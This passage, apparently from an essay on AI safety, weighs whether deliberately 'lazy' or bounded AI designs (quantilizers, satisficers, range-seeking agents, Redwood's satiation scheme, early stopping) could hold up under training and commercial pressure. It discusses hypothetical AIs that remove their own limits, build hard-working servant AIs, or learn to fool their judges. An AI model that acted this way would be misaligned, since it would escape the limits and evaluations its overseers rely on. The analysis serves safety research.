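In the online answers to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a huge international effort to train an AI not to try too hard. Developers would penalise it for doing more than a task needed and for persisting when a problem took too much effort. The two predict this would produce only "a surface patch". The AI might really be a little lazy at first, but they expect the laziness to disappear as developers push it to do something like cure cancer, or as it changes itself.

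Metoyer's results give this some support, because his agents didn't learn what the reward favoured. But the agents did too little, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares predict that a capable AI would do too much. Their prediction still rests mainly on their view that a mind which pushes without limit has a simpler structure.

The objection is weaker against a quantilizer, since developers could write its rule in ordinary code instead of hoping that training would produce it. They could have a language model that imitates people suggest 100 plans and use the code to choose one. The limit would last as long as nobody changed the code and the model kept suggesting what people would do. If developers used reinforcement learning to make the suggestions more effective, the model might stop being a trusted source of plans.

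The Redwood proposal doesn't need a lazy AI, because it satisfies wants the AI already has. The proposal becomes vulnerable when developers train the AI to work harder even though those wants are satisfied. Heitzig's agents are harder to judge, because a large neural network might learn only a rough version of the range he would build into the learning algorithm.

Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that a lazy superintelligence might build a hard-working AI, much as a person who hates work would be glad to have a tireless servant. Building one might be just as easy for it as doing the job itself. Elsewhere in the online answers to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they add that a lazy AI wouldn't mind removing its own laziness if that took little enough effort. Armstrong's satisficer turns itself into a maximiser for much the same reason.

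*Embedded Agency* points out that a quantilizer has no special reason to remain one when it improves itself or builds new agents. MIRI replies that a quantilizer will rarely hand its work to a maximiser if doing so would be bizarre for the trusted source. This reply works only while people rarely hand work to maximisers. If one manager in 200 would hand the factory to a maximiser, and those plans had the highest expected utility, a quantilizer with a q of 0.01 would do so half the time. As people give more of their work to powerful AI systems, this protection weakens.

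A range-seeking agent has a better defence, at least in theory. If its servant went on to make a trillion paperclips, the total would exceed the range, so the agent would have to reject the plan or build in an off switch. But if the user specified only the number of paperclips on Friday, the agent would ignore whatever the servant did on Saturday. Under the Redwood scheme, the threat of losing payments discourages an AI from building a servant, provided that developers would notice.

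Building a more driven AI as a servant is also risky for a lazy AI. Yudkowsky and Soares think people can't reliably give an AI the goals they want, and the lazy AI might have the same difficulty with its servant. A servant with different goals could deprive it of its comfortable life. A superintelligence might know how to avoid this, but a system only slightly more capable than people might have good reason to do the work itself.

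### Whether anyone would buy a system with a limit

Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that companies would build lazy AI even if they could. Customers want their requests carried out well, and companies want to keep customers using their products. In *Can we just train AIs to be more passive and docile?*, another of the book's online answers, they write that when AI systems seemed a bit lazy, labs retrained them to push harder. Yudkowsky and Soares expect this to continue, because harder problems require more initiative.

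This is a strong objection to systems that give up easily, but an agent can be persistent and still stop when it has done enough. For a task with a clear end, such an agent is the better product.

An AI with a built-in limit is harder to sell when customers want the best possible result. One commenter asked Heitzig whether an AI that never optimised would refuse to find the cheapest flight from London to New York. A range-seeking agent could find one for under £400, which would satisfy many people, but a rival that found one for £310 would probably get more customers. A company that managed investments would face much stronger pressure to outperform its rivals.

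The objection barely applies to early stopping. A model that has learned to fool its judge is a worse product, so companies have good commercial reasons to stop training when quality peaks, if they can find that point. They may have less reason when customers can't easily tell that quality has fallen, as with the legal model that gave more wrong answers while sounding more like a lawyer.

Redwood Research found that people who commented on drafts disagreed sharply about whether satiating an AI would make it less useful. Some couldn't see why it would, while others were nearly certain that it would. Developers can test this before they release a system. If the loss of usefulness is small, a company might accept it in return for an AI that is less inclined to cheat.

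Quantilizers may face the most difficult commercial pressure, because a company can get better results just by lowering q. In the earlier example of employees' plans, going from 100 plans to 1,000 raised the best score by 11 points. For a system that approximates a quantilizer, the same change would also raise the limit on expected harm from 100 to 1,000 times the source's expected harm. If people would cause a disaster once in ten million decisions, the system could cause one in every 10,000 decisions instead of one in every 100,000. The company would see the better plans immediately, but it might make thousands of decisions before it saw a disaster.
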